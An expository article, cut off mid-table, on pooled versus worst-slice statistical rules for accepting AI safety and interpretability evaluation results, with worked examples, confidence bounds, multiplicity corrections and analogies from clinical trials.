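# Pooled and worst-slice criteria for accepting interpretability and safety evaluation results

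## What it means to accept a result on average or slice by slice

An acceptance criterion is a rule that turns test results into a decision. AI developers and researchers use these rules to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, whether a safeguard against misuse works, or whether a proposed explanation of how a model does a task is right. The tests usually cover several kinds of task, and a model rarely does equally well on all of them. Under a pooled criterion, the evaluator accepts if the weighted average over all the kinds of task meets the limit. Under a worst-slice criterion, a bad result on any single kind can block acceptance, even if the average meets the limit.

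European regulation already expects developers to have some criterion. Developers who sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code attached to the AI Act, and whose models pose systemic risks commit to specifying what level of risk they will accept and to deciding on that basis whether to go ahead with a model (Future of Life Institute, *Code of Practice Explorer*). They write the criteria themselves. In practice, companies publish long lists of results by category. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, covers a range of safety categories. OpenAI ran those tests without the surrounding safeguards to make sure that the model's own behaviour "meets our safety bar".

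### Slices of a test

A slice is a defined part of the test cases, such as a task family, a category of harm, a language or a prompt template. The equivalent in medicine is a subgroup. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) uses the word for all the test examples that share some yes/no property. In one of the paper's audits, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, was given 160 questions that each required it to find a code in a set of linked tables. It answered 102 correctly, an error rate of 36%. That average describes few of the questions well. The model was wrong on 65% of the questions that took three lookups to get from a project to its code, but on only 7.5% of those that took one.

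Safety tests have the same structure on a larger scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports tests of harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, or 112 combinations. The headline figure combines them all. The model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time, compared with 96.34% for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic traced most of the gap to a single area, illegal substances. Slices can also move in opposite directions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, issued three weeks later, reports that the model did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons and worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. Averaging the three would partly cancel those changes.

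Finer slices contain fewer cases each. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) gives a medical example with 5,000 patients in the test set. It includes 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and only six Hispanic women over 80.

Researchers in interpretability, the study of how models compute their outputs, face the same choice. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers believe carries out a given task. Its faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour on that task when the rest of the model is disabled. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a scale on which a perfect circuit scores 1 and a model with every component disabled scores 0. A score of 0.20, as reported in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer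 Language Models* (2024), means that the circuit recovers 20% of the effect the researchers measured in the full model. Researchers compute the score over many prompts, which can also be divided into slices.

Two short formulas cover all these cases. Let $p_k$ be the failure rate in slice $k$ and $w_k$ the weight that the evaluator gives that slice, with the weights adding up to 1. Then

$$\text{pooled failure rate} = \sum_k w_k\,p_k, \qquad \text{worst-slice failure rate} = \max_k\, p_k .$$

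If every test case counts equally, $w_k$ is the slice's share of the cases. When higher scores are better, the worst slice is the one with the lowest score. An average cannot exceed its largest component, so the worst-slice failure rate is at least as high as the pooled rate. The two are equal only when every slice with nonzero weight fails at the same rate.

### Eight families and four failures

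Suppose a developer sets a failure limit of 3% and then tests a model on eight task families, with 50 prompts in each. The model fails four of the 400 prompts, all of them in family A.

| Task family | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 4 | 8% |
| B to H, each | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| All eight | 400 | 4 | 1% |

The pooled rate is a third of the limit, but family A's rate is more than twice the limit. Two reviewers could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether to accept the model, because one cares about the average prompt and the other about a user whose requests all fall in family A. They could also disagree about how much anyone can conclude from 50 prompts, which is a statistical question that requires defining a few terms.

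### Allowing for chance

How to interpret the 8% depends first on what it measures. NIST's *New Report*, which introduced the US standards agency's guidance on evaluation statistics in February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. If the developer makes claims only about the prompts in the test, it doesn't matter which 50 ended up in family A. But most developers want to make claims about the requests that users will send later, which makes the 50 prompts a sample.

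A sample gives a noisy estimate. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing evaluations, argues that the field has mostly treated scores as exact measurements and left out the error bars. Scores can vary even when the questions stay the same. Language models ordinarily produce text by random sampling, so two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models.

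An upper **confidence bound** is the highest true failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the observed result. If a slice of 20 prompts produces no failures, the 95% upper bound is about 14%, because a model with a true failure rate of 14% would pass all 20 prompts about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). The result is therefore weak evidence that the slice meets a 3% limit. The 95% means that, over many repeated tests, bounds calculated this way would lie above the true rate at least 95% of the time. People often misread it as a probability about a single result. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found misreadings of this kind even among people with advanced statistical training.

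The 14% comes from an exact calculation with binomial probabilities. The more familiar formula, an average plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, works badly on small slices. After 20 successes in a row, it gives a margin of error of zero, which would mean the model could never fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested that formula in simulations and found that with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends other methods for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions, and nearly every slice is that small.

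A **significance test** calculates how often chance would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed if a starting assumption, called the null hypothesis, were true. Under the null hypothesis that a slice fails at exactly the 3% limit, ten prompts would give two or more failures about 3.5% of the time. That is below the usual 5% cut-off, so an evaluator who saw two failures in ten would call the excess over the limit statistically significant. A result that misses the cut-off does not show that the null hypothesis is true. OpenAI reports that Astra generally improved on the previous model in image tests, and calls a drop in the hate category not statistically significant. Either chance or a real decline could have produced that drop, and the fewer the test images, the larger the real decline that could go unnoticed.

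Any acceptance rule can make two kinds of error. **False acceptance** means accepting a result when the claimed property does not hold, and **false rejection** means rejecting it when the property does hold. Consider a crude rule for the 3% limit: run 20 prompts and accept if none fails. A model with a true failure rate of 5% exceeds the limit but would pass 36% of the time. A model with a true rate of 1% is well within the limit but would be rejected 18% of the time. Allowing one failure in the 20 would cut the 1% model's chance of rejection to about 2%, but raise the 5% model's chance of passing to about 74%. The evaluator needs more prompts to reduce both errors.

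Both errors depend on what the developer claims. If family A's true failure rate is 8% and the other families never fail, accepting the model as "below 3% on average" is correct, but accepting it as "below 3% in every family" is a false acceptance.

**Power** is the probability that a test detects a real difference or demonstrates a real pass. In the crude rule above, the power to catch the 5% model is 64%. Tests that compare slices often have much less power. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the same size as their 160-question one, with a single real pattern: errors were ten percentage points more common in one half of the questions than in the other. Their procedure confirmed the pattern in 3.3% of the simulations, and reached about 80% only when the difference grew to 36 or 37 points. The procedure is cautious, with a second check on separate questions, but an audit of this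 size that reports no difference between slices provides little evidence that the slices are alike.

### Two opposite mistakes

The first mistake is to trust an average that conceals a failing slice. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, studied how models perform on data from a new setting, such as chest X-rays from a different hospital. Models that do well in the old setting usually do well on average in the new one. But according to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the model with the best average could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the new data. The team found these cases by searching for examples that break the usual pattern, so the figures are better evidence of how large a concealed failure can be than of how often one occurs.

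A safety guarantee can fail in the same way. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) describes a group of language models that either acts on its answer or holds back, depending on a threshold set on pooled data. The threshold worked well in most subject areas. But in law and three reasoning tasks, only 71% to 81% of the answers the system acted on were right, and the paper lists those areas as likely failures instead of claiming that the system is safe throughout.

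The second mistake is to take the worst of several noisy results at face value. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 1% in each of eight families. With 50 prompts per family, a given family has about a 9% chance of showing two or more failures, which is an observed rate of at least 4%. The chance that at least one of the eight will do so is about 53%, so a reviewer who looks only at the worst family would see a rate above the 3% limit in more than half of such tests. Searching through more slices makes this worse. Repantis and colleagues shuffled a model's errors at random among the questions of a public benchmark, which removed any real link between errors and slices, and then looked for patterns among 41 candidate properties. In 23% of the shuffles, their procedure still picked out at least one property, and in 8.5% at least one survived the check on separate questions.

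Statisticians call this a tradeoff between bias and noise. *SureMap* (2024), a paper on estimating performance group by group, starts from two simple options. The first is to estimate each group from its own cases alone, which is noisy when there are few of them. The second is to use the overall average for every group, which is biased whenever the groups differ but varies much less, and can be closer to the truth when samples are small. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), about language models that stand in for survey respondents, advises researchers to publish the worst group's result next to the average. It also says that a group with thirty human respondents cannot support a strong claim of validity "in either direction". Family A has only 50 prompts, so its result may have a similar limitation.

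### The same dispute in medicine

Doctors and statisticians have argued over this choice for decades. A clinical trial reports an average effect over patients who differ in age, sex and severity of illness. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, considered two questions that doctors want answered, whether a treatment helps on average and which recognisable categories of patient it helps most. Peto argued that subgroup results can seldom answer the second question directly, because they are too insensitive to reveal many real differences and also produce false ones. In one trial, for example, aspirin appeared useless for heart-attack patients born under two particular star signs. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* repeats the usual advice that the overall result is a better guide to the direction of a subgroup's effect than the subgroup's own figures.

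Others press for more subgroup results. *Age-treatment subgroup analyses in Cochrane intervention reviews* notes that the US drug regulator and the National Institutes of Health encourage researchers to consider specific demographic groups, despite long-standing criticism of subgroup analysis. According to *Cumulative subgroup analysis to reduce waste in clinical research for individualised medicine*, 44% of 469 trials published in core clinical journals in 2007 reported subgroup analyses. The debate continued in 2023, when Roes and Wittes (2023) published a panel discussion on the opportunities and challenges of subgroup analysis in *14th Annual University of Pennsylvania Conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*.

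Medicine's preference for the overall result makes most sense when a treatment that helps most patients probably helps the rest too. It is less clear that a model which refuses harmful requests in seven task families will refuse them in the eighth, and the weakness Anthropic found on illegal substances is a reason to doubt it.

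## What each acceptance rule proves

An evaluator can apply a worst-slice criterion in three ways: require evidence that every slice meets the limit, accept the model unless there is evidence that some slice violates it, or compare the worst raw score with the limit. Together with the pooled criterion, these make four rules. In the eight-family example, two accept the model and two reject it.

### Four verdicts on the same 400 prompts

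Suppose slice $k$ has $n_k$ prompts and $x_k$ failures, and let $\delta$ be the limit, which is 3% here. Let $U_k$ be the upper confidence bound on the slice's true failure rate $p_k$, and $L_k$ the lower bound, which is the lowest true rate reasonably compatible with so many failures. For one-sided 95% bounds,

$$U_k=\max\{p:\Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(n_k,p)\le x_k]\ge 0.05\},\qquad L_k=\min\{p:\Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(n_k,p)\ge x_k]\ge 0.05\},$$

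where $\mathrm{Bin}(n,p)$ is the number of failures in $n$ prompts that each fail independently with probability $p$. A slice with no failures has a lower bound of zero and an upper bound of $1-0.05^{1/n_k}$.

| Rule | Accept if | Eight-family example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | the upper bound on the average is at most $\delta$ | 4 failures in 400: upper bound 2.3% | Accept |
| Every slice shown to pass | $U_k \le \delta$ in every slice | B to H: upper bound 5.8%; A: 17% | Reject |
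| No slice shown to fail | $L_k \le \delta$ in every slice | A: lower bound 2.8% | Accept, narrowly |
| Worst observed slice | $x_k/n_k \le \delta$ in every slice | A: 8% | Reject |

The pooled rule requires the developer to prove a claim only about the average failure rate. With 400 prompts, it accepts up to six failures wherever they fall, so all six could have been among family A's 50 prompts, a 12% failure rate, without changing the verdict. Bounding the average by $\delta$ does loosely bound each slice. Since $w_k p_k$ is one of the terms in the sum, $p_k$ cannot exceed $\delta/w_k$, which is 24% for one of eight equally weighted families. With enough equally weighted slices, this bound reaches 100% and no longer limits the failure rate in any one slice. Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 had 112 combinations of language and policy area. If they all counted equally, failing every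 request in one of them would add only 0.9 percentage points to the average.

The pooled bound also treats all 400 prompts as if they had the same failure rate. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (Li and Yu, 2026), a paper on AI systems that recommend what to do about medical images, justifies this simplification with a 1956 result by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding. Mixing slices with different rates makes extreme totals less likely, provided the cut-off is at least one failure away from the expected number. That condition holds here because the cut-off is six failures and a model exactly at the limit would produce 12 on average.

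"Every slice shown to pass" puts the burden of proof on the developer in each slice separately. Seven families had no failures in 50 prompts, but each still blocks acceptance because a model that fails 5.8% of the time would have a one in 20 chance of getting the same result. Bringing a family's upper bound under 3% takes 99 prompts without a failure, so no model could have passed this test under this rule. The rejection is therefore as much a result of the test's size as of the model's behavior.

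"No slice shown to fail" puts the burden of proof on the critic. If family A's true failure rate were exactly 3%, it would produce four or more failures in 50 about 6.3% of the time, just over the usual 5% cut-off. A fifth failure would have reversed the verdict. The rule favours acceptance when data are thin, and an untested slice always passes. A family with a true failure rate of 8% passes 63% of the time with 50 prompts and 81% of the time with ten, so a developer can improve the odds of acceptance by testing less. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), from the US drug regulator, the FDA, warns companies of the same weakness, that a test may find nothing simply because the sample was too small.

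The worst-observed-slice rule puts the burden of proof on neither side. It is exactly right if the developer's claim covers only the prompts in the test, because then there is no sampling error. For a claim about future requests, small samples can make it wrongly reject some models and wrongly accept others. With 33 or fewer prompts in a family, a single failure puts the raw rate above 3%. If each of the eight families had 20 prompts, the rule would have about an 80% chance of rejecting a model with a true failure rate of 1% in every family. A single family with a true rate of 5% would still often pass, as it did under the crude 20-prompt rule.

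Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, express the burden of proof as two opposed null hypotheses. The model's null is that every sufficiently large subgroup meets the target, and an auditor rejects it by finding one that does not. The auditor's null is that the auditor's search will eventually find a failing subgroup, and it is rejected after enough good results. Rejecting the auditor's null shows only that the model passed that particular audit. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two hypotheses become exact opposites in the long run, but only if the auditor's method is certain to eventually find a failing subgroup whenever one exists. They warn against concluding that a model is robust everywhere just because a weak auditor found no failures.

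### Why requiring every test to pass needs no correction

Statisticians usually make each test stricter when they run eight tests instead of one, because each test is another chance for error. An evaluator who accepts only when all eight families pass doesn't need this correction. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) shows this for upholstery fabric, which has to meet separate standards for strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. The buyer starts by assuming that at least one property misses its standard, tests each property at the 5% level, and accepts the fabric only if every test shows that the standard is met.

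The proof takes one line. If the fabric is unacceptable, some property $j$ misses its standard, and then

$$\Pr(\text{accept})=\Pr(\text{every property passes})\le\Pr(\text{property } j \text{ passes})\le 0.05 .$$

The other tests cannot raise a bad product's chance of acceptance, so it stays at or below 5% however many tests there are. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test because the null hypothesis is a union (at least one slice fails) and acceptance requires an intersection (every slice passes).

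The argument holds whether or not the tests are independent. Berger's fabric specification listed nine standards, some checked by measurement and others by counting how many samples passed, and several of the properties were probably correlated. Berger thought a realistic joint model of all nine would be very difficult to build, but each was easy to test alone. Language models present the same difficulty, since a weakness on one family of prompts may well affect a neighbouring family.

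Berger also showed that, under mild conditions, the risk of false acceptance can get arbitrarily close to 5%, so the test is not needlessly strict. The risk approaches 5% when one property just misses its standard and all the others are excellent, which is roughly the pattern in the eight-family example. The test is much less likely to accept a model with several bad families. If two families are exactly at the limit and their results are independent, the chance that both pass is at most 0.25%.

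Berger used a 1952 theorem by Erich Lehmann to show that, under stronger conditions, no test with the same protection has more power than the worst-slice test, provided that improving a slice's score never turns an acceptance into a rejection. *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026) notes that statisticians have since found more powerful tests by giving up that property, but that these tests lead to counterintuitive conclusions. They seem a poor choice for safety evaluations, because a developer could lose an acceptance by making the model better.

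The main drawback of requiring every slice to pass is lost power. Suppose a model meets the limit in all eight families, and each family's test has an 80% chance of demonstrating it. If the results are independent, all eight tests succeed only 17% of the time ($0.8^8$). To have an 80% chance of accepting the model, the evaluator needs about 97% power in each family, which requires more prompts. The loss is smaller if results are correlated across families. Berger uses terms from industry for the two errors, calling false acceptance the consumer's risk and false rejection the producer's risk. Requiring every slice to pass controls the consumer's risk, but the producer needs a larger test to keep the producer's risk low.

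### Medicines that must succeed on every count

Drug regulators have long experience with this rule. The FDA calls outcomes co-primary endpoints when each is so important that a drug counts as effective only if the trial demonstrates an effect on all of them. A migraine drug, for example, may have to relieve both headache pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea or sensitivity to light. Trials of combination vaccines are closer to a test with slices, because companies typically design them to demonstrate success against every pathogen the vaccine covers.

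The FDA's statistical advice follows from Berger's argument. The agency asks for no multiplicity correction, because the trial succeeds only if every endpoint does, but it warns that this requirement reduces power. Two independent endpoints with 80% power each give the trial a 64% chance of success, and raising each to about 90% brings the total back to roughly 80%. The agency recommends thinking carefully before requiring more than two endpoints, unless the others are clinically very important. It rejects proposals to make up for the lost power by testing each endpoint at a looser level, such as 6% or 7% instead of 5%, because that would weaken the evidence on aspects of the disease that the agency considers critical. The same objection applies to an evaluator who loosens the test in each family because a model has to pass in many families.

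Drugs that combine two ingredients must meet a similar requirement. According to *The superiority of a drug combination over each of its components* (Gibson and Overall, 1989), a company must show that the combination beats each ingredient alone, at that ingredient's most appropriate dose. Beating the average of the two would prove little, since one ingredient might produce the whole effect. In *Testing Whether an Identified Treatment Is Best*, Laska and Meisner (1989) studied the general problem of showing that a particular treatment is better than each of several others. Under their min test, the treatment counts as best only if every separate comparison is significant at the chosen level, so the weakest comparison determines the result. They proved that, under mild conditions, the min test is optimal among tests with Lehmann's sensible property, however the comparisons are correlated,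 and published tables of the sample sizes it needs.

If a company tests the combination at several doses and counts success at any of them, it must correct for the number of doses, because each one adds another chance of a false positive. Within a single dose, no correction is necessary because the combination must beat both ingredients. Buchheister and Lehmacher compared several procedures for this design. They point out that two earlier tests, which assess all the doses together, do not identify which dose combinations are better than their ingredients. Similarly, a pooled verdict on eight task families does not identify which families meet the criterion.

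### Searching for a failing slice

"No slice shown to fail" gives the critic eight chances to block the model. Suppose every family meets the limit, but each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^8$, or 34%. This is the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false finding in a group of tests. (The "family" here is the group of tests, not a task family.)

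The lecture notes *Hypothesis Testing* call this construction a union-intersection test, the reverse of Berger's. The null hypothesis is that every slice is fine, and one bad result is enough to reject it. The ordinary two-sided t test works this way. It checks whether an average differs from some value by combining a test for "too high" with a test for "too low", and it rejects the null hypothesis if either test does.

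In the eight-family example, the false-alarm rate is lower than 34% because failures come in whole numbers. With 50 prompts per family, it takes five failures to show that a family breaks the 3% limit. A family exactly at the limit produces five or more only 1.7% of the time, so eight such families would trigger at least one false alarm about 13% of the time. Families below the limit would trigger false alarms less often. As the number of prompts grows, the rate for eight families at the limit approaches 34%.

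The oldest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With eight tests and an overall level of 5%, each test gets 0.625%. The correction works because the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the tests' separate chances of error, here 5%. This holds however the tests are correlated.

The Holm procedure gives the same protection as Bonferroni and can identify more failing slices. The evaluator sorts the slices' p-values, which measure how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme, from smallest to largest. The smallest is compared with $0.05/8$, the next with $0.05/7$, then $0.05/6$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose the three smallest are 0.004, 0.007 and 0.030. Bonferroni identifies one failing slice, because only 0.004 is below 0.00625. Holm identifies two, because 0.007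 is also below $0.05/7\approx0.0071$, and then stops at 0.030. The two methods always agree on whether the whole model passes, because Holm's first step is the Bonferroni test. Holm is useful when the developer needs to know which slices to repair.

Either correction makes this safety check laxer. In the eight-family example, it raises the number of failures needed to block the model from five to six. A family with a true failure rate of 8% would then go undetected 79% of the time instead of 63%. The correction protects the developer from false alarms but leaves users more exposed to failures the check misses.

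Drug trials usually correct for multiplicity to avoid false claims that a drug works. If a company can claim success on any one of ten independent endpoints, and each has a 2.5% chance of wrongly favouring the drug, the chance of a false claim rises to about 22%. When the tests look for harm instead, the same correction makes it harder to establish a warning. Benda (2017), in *Regulatory issues with multiplicity*, a talk on the European drug regulator's guideline, therefore called adjustment "counterproductive" when tests serve to flag potential risks. Benda noted that failing to prove harm does not show that harm is absent, which is what the regulator aims to show.

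Correcting for multiple comparisons can still be reasonable when evaluators search for failures. If blocking a release is costly and nobody rechecks flagged slices, a 34% false-alarm rate may be too high. But a developer who applies Bonferroni to a safety check is wrong to call the result more rigorous. The correction requires stronger evidence to conclude that a slice fails, which makes the check less rigorous about the claim the public relies on, that the slice passes.

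### Publishing a list of the slices that passed

Some evaluators want to report which slices passed, even if others did not. Berger's argument does not apply to such reports, because it covers only the single claim that everything passes. A list such as "families C, D and F meet the limit" contains three claims, and readers may rely on any one of them. If all eight families were just over the limit, each would have up to a 5% chance of being listed by luck, and the chance of at least one false assurance could again reach 34%. In this case, correcting for multiple comparisons makes the test stricter and protects users.

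Li and Yu took this approach. Their system looks at medical images and recommends actions, and they measured how often it would send a patient with a severe condition to a harmful one, such as routine follow-up for a melanoma. They tested overall and subgroup claims for many versions of the system, so they divided their 5% error allowance among well over a thousand tests. On a set of skin images, the error rate among all severe cases met a 5% limit, as did the rate for melanoma, which had 302 cases and an upper bound of 4.88%. The system made no errors on the 42 cases of squamous-cell carcinoma, a rarer cancer, but Li and Yu did not certify that subgroup because its corrected upper bound was 21.6%.

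Most of that 21.6% comes from the correction. Without it, the bound for zero errors in 42 cases would be 6.9%, which is still above the limit because there were too few cases.

The FDA also describes Yosef Hochberg's procedure, which can support either the all-or-nothing claim or a partial list of passing slices. It starts with the largest p-value. If that is below 5%, every slice passes with no further adjustment, as in Berger's test. Otherwise, the procedure moves to the smaller p-values in turn, with increasingly strict thresholds. Unlike Bonferroni and Holm, it can allow too many false passes when results are negatively correlated.

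### When the auditor chooses slices along the way

All of these corrections require a fixed number of tests, which an auditor doesn't have when probing a model interactively and following up whatever looks suspicious. Zhou and colleagues instead treat the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with one unit of money and, before each prompt, picks a slice and bets that it fails more often than the limit allows. The payouts are set so that no strategy makes money on average if every slice meets the limit. In that case, the chance that the auditor's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, regardless of how the auditor chooses slices or when they stop. Reaching 20 units is therefore evidence at the 5% level that some slice exceeds the limit.

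In the simplest version, an auditor who bets on a failure rate of 8% against the 3% limit multiplies the money by $0.08/0.03$ after each failure and by $0.92/0.97$ after each success. Betting on family A through all 50 prompts would have turned one unit into about 4.4. That is some evidence against the family but well short of 20, which is consistent with the narrow acceptance in the table. An auditor who also bet this way on the other seven families would have lost nearly all the money staked on them. Searching for a bad family therefore still weakens the overall evidence, but through lost bets on good families instead of a correction at the end. Zhou and colleagues report reaching firm conclusions with as few as 20 observations in some cases, which is useful when an expert has to grade each answer.

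### Why the worst raw score is too pessimistic

The worst observed slice is the one that combines a high true failure rate with bad luck, and the raw score cannot separate the two. Suppose all eight families truly fail at 3%, so that the model is exactly at the limit everywhere. A given family shows four or more failures in 50 about 6.3% of the time. The chance that at least one of the eight does so is

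$$1-(1-0.063)^8\approx 0.40 .$$

Even though every family has the same true failure rate, the worst observed rate would be 8% or more in about 40% of such tests. On average, it would be 6.7%, more than twice the true rate. The worst-observed-slice rule would reject this model 99% of the time, because two failures in one family are enough to exceed 3%.

Each family's raw rate is an unbiased estimate if the evaluator chose that family in advance, but choosing it because it came out worst biases the estimate. Finer slicing increases this bias. With 16 families of 50 prompts, the chance that at least one family shows an 8% result rises from 40% to 65%. Under this rule, a developer who reports results in more detail is more likely to be rejected than one who uses broad categories, which is a bad incentive for a safety standard.

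The same problem affects methods that train models to treat groups fairly. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) criticises a range of them as "certainty-blind" because they react to any observed gap between subgroups, whether or not it can be distinguished from sampling noise. The paper proposes accounting for statistical reliability in both the audit and the training.

Family A's 8% is harder to dismiss than it looks from these figures. If every family had a true rate of 3%, we would expect about 12 failures spread over several families, but the test produced only four, all in Family A. Determining whether this pattern reflects a real difference between families requires a heterogeneity test, because the worst raw score alone can't show it.

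### Hybrid rules

An evaluator can require a good average and also set a looser limit for each slice. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) preregistered a rule of this kind. The study compared ways for one AI agent to pass a user's requirements to another, with each way as one arm of the experiment. A small pilot first tested whether the software could read the models' final answers. It could pass only if at most 10% of all answers, and at most 25% of the answers in each arm, were unreadable. The check covered formatting, not safety, and it used raw percentages with no allowance for chance.

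Other parts of the same check had no pooled component. One capped failures at 10% in every arm at the step where the first agent writes out the requirements. The first pilot exceeded that limit, with 67% failures in the arms that used a structured format without a signed list of requirements. The model had been wrapping valid answers in an extra label that the software wasn't built to handle. Chen and colleagues fixed the software and ran a second pilot, which had no failures on these checks. They later added a second model without running a pilot for it, and report that its 22% failure rate at this step would have exceeded the limit.

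Setting the slice limit higher than the pooled limit makes sense because small slices are noisier. Suppose the evaluator in the eight-family example keeps the pooled rule and adds a ceiling of 10% on each family's raw failure rate. Family A's 8% is under the ceiling, so the model is accepted. With 50 prompts per family, six failures exceed the ceiling, which is also the cut-off under the Bonferroni correction. If every family had a true failure rate of 3%, at least one would exceed the ceiling only about 3% of the time. A family with a true rate of 20% would exceed it 95% of the time, but one with a true rate of 8% would do so only 21% of the time. The ceiling gives good protection against a family far over the pooled limit, but little against one moderately over it.

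Adding the ceiling cannot increase the risk of falsely accepting the claim about the average, because, as in Berger's proof, an extra condition can only turn an acceptance into a rejection. It also adds a second way to reject a good model. Passing both conditions proves only the claim about the average. The developer can also report that no family's raw rate exceeded 10%, but not that every family's true rate is below 10%, because the upper bound for family A is 17%.

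Li and Yu built a hybrid in which a weak slice limits what the developer may claim but does not block acceptance. They refused a certificate for squamous-cell carcinoma, but the certificate for severe cases as a whole still stands. Separate certificates are more informative than a single verdict, but they protect patients only if the people using the system read the refusal and act on it, for instance by sending those cases to a specialist.

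The FDA leaves more to judgement when a trial combines several outcomes into one, such as heart attack, stroke or death. The formal test uses the combined rate, so it is a pooled criterion, and reviewers then examine each component. In RENAAL, a trial in patients with kidney disease, 52% of the first events were a doubling of a blood marker, 19% were kidney failure and 29% were deaths. The most common event, a laboratory result, could dominate the combined rate. The FDA warns that a drug can succeed on the combined outcome while making a more important component worse, and that this could cast doubt on the drug's value.

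## Choosing the slices and their weights before seeing the results

The four acceptance rules all apply to slices that have already been chosen. In the eight-family example, someone chose to use eight families of 50 prompts each. A developer who makes these choices after seeing the results can often determine whether the results are accepted.

### How finely to divide the test

Suppose a model's true failure rate is 1% on every kind of prompt. An evaluator tests it on 400 prompts and applies the worst-observed-slice rule with a 3% limit. The chance of rejection depends heavily on how the evaluator divides the prompts.

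| Division of the 400 prompts | Failures in one slice that put it over 3% | Chance of rejecting the model |
|---|---|---|
| One slice of 400 | 13 | below 0.1% |
| Two slices of 200 | 7 | about 1% |
| Eight slices of 50 | 2 | 53% |
| Forty slices of 10 | 1 | 98% |

Finer slices make the rule stricter and noisier, because a single failure changes a small slice's rate a lot. Coarser slices make the rule more like pooling. If the evaluator merges family A with three families that had no failures, the combined slice has four failures in 200 prompts, or 2%, and passes.

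"Every slice shown to pass" also gets harder to satisfy, because each slice needs at least 99 prompts, or 792 for eight slices and 3,960 for forty. Under "no slice shown to fail", extra slices add false alarms unless the evaluator corrects for them. With the Bonferroni correction, a slice of ten prompts would need four failures to block the model. If family A's true failure rate were 8% throughout, dividing it into five such slices would cut the chance of catching it from 21% to about 3%. A developer could therefore weaken this version of the rule by reporting more slices.

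Measures of the gap between groups have a similar problem. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated 5,000 people divided into five to 150 equal groups. All six measures they tested, including the difference between the best and worst group, came out too high on average, and the error grew with the number of groups. This happened even when the model was equally accurate for everyone. A model could therefore look more uneven across 40 languages than across 15 age groups just because there are more languages.

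Evaluators often leave out very small groups or merge them into an "other" category, according to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. Either choice can remove a failing group from a worst-slice rule without anyone deciding that its failures are acceptable.

### Grounds for a separate slice

It makes sense to give a slice its own verdict when it covers a separate harm or a separate group of users. If a model gives instructions for a biological weapon, a perfect score on avoiding insults doesn't offset that failure. Someone who writes only in Swahili experiences the failure rate in Swahili, whatever the average over seven languages.

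Each attack surface, or route by which an attacker can reach a model, should also have its own slice. An attacker might type a harmful request directly or hide instructions in a web page that the model will read. Attackers can choose the route that works best, so the average over routes is a poor measure of what a determined attacker could achieve.

The last ground for making a slice is that the model may fail on it through a different mechanism. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma et al., 2022) gives an example from chest X-rays. Some models that detect collapsed lungs have learned to look for chest drains, which doctors insert as treatment. These models often make mistakes on patients without drains, for whom a missed diagnosis could be life-threatening. A test set made up mostly of treated patients would hide these mistakes. Researchers who study circuits can divide prompts by template for the same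 reason.

If two proposed slices involve the same harm, users, attack route and likely mechanism, the evaluator has little reason to separate them, and merging them gives a larger sample.

### Four ways to set the weights

A pooled criterion also requires deciding how much each slice counts. The simplest method weights each slice by its number of test cases, so whoever writes the test sets the weights. Adding 400 easy prompts to families B to H would halve the pooled failure rate from 1% to 0.5% without changing the model. Weighting every family equally prevents this, but splitting a family in two then doubles its weight relative to the other families.

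Weighting slices by expected use estimates how often ordinary users will encounter a failure. In the eight-family example, the pooled rate would be 3.2%, which is over the limit, if 40% of real requests fell in family A, but only 0.16% if 2% did. These weights suit accidental errors better than misuse, because attackers will concentrate on whichever requests work.

Weighting by severity counts a failure more heavily the more harmful it is. If a failure in family A were five times as bad as one elsewhere, A would get five-twelfths of the total weight and the result would be 3.3%. That number is an index of harm, not a failure rate, so the developer would need a new justification for the 3% limit.

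Heavy weights also make the average noisier, because when family A has 40% of the weight, the result depends mostly on its 50 prompts. Publishing the weight at which the verdict would change helps. The observed average exceeds 3% once family A's weight passes 37.5%, so readers who disagree about the exact weight may still agree on the verdict.

### When the average reverses the ranking

Weights can even make the better model look worse. Suppose two models each face 1,000 cases, some easy and some hard.

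| | Failures on easy cases | Failures on hard cases | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
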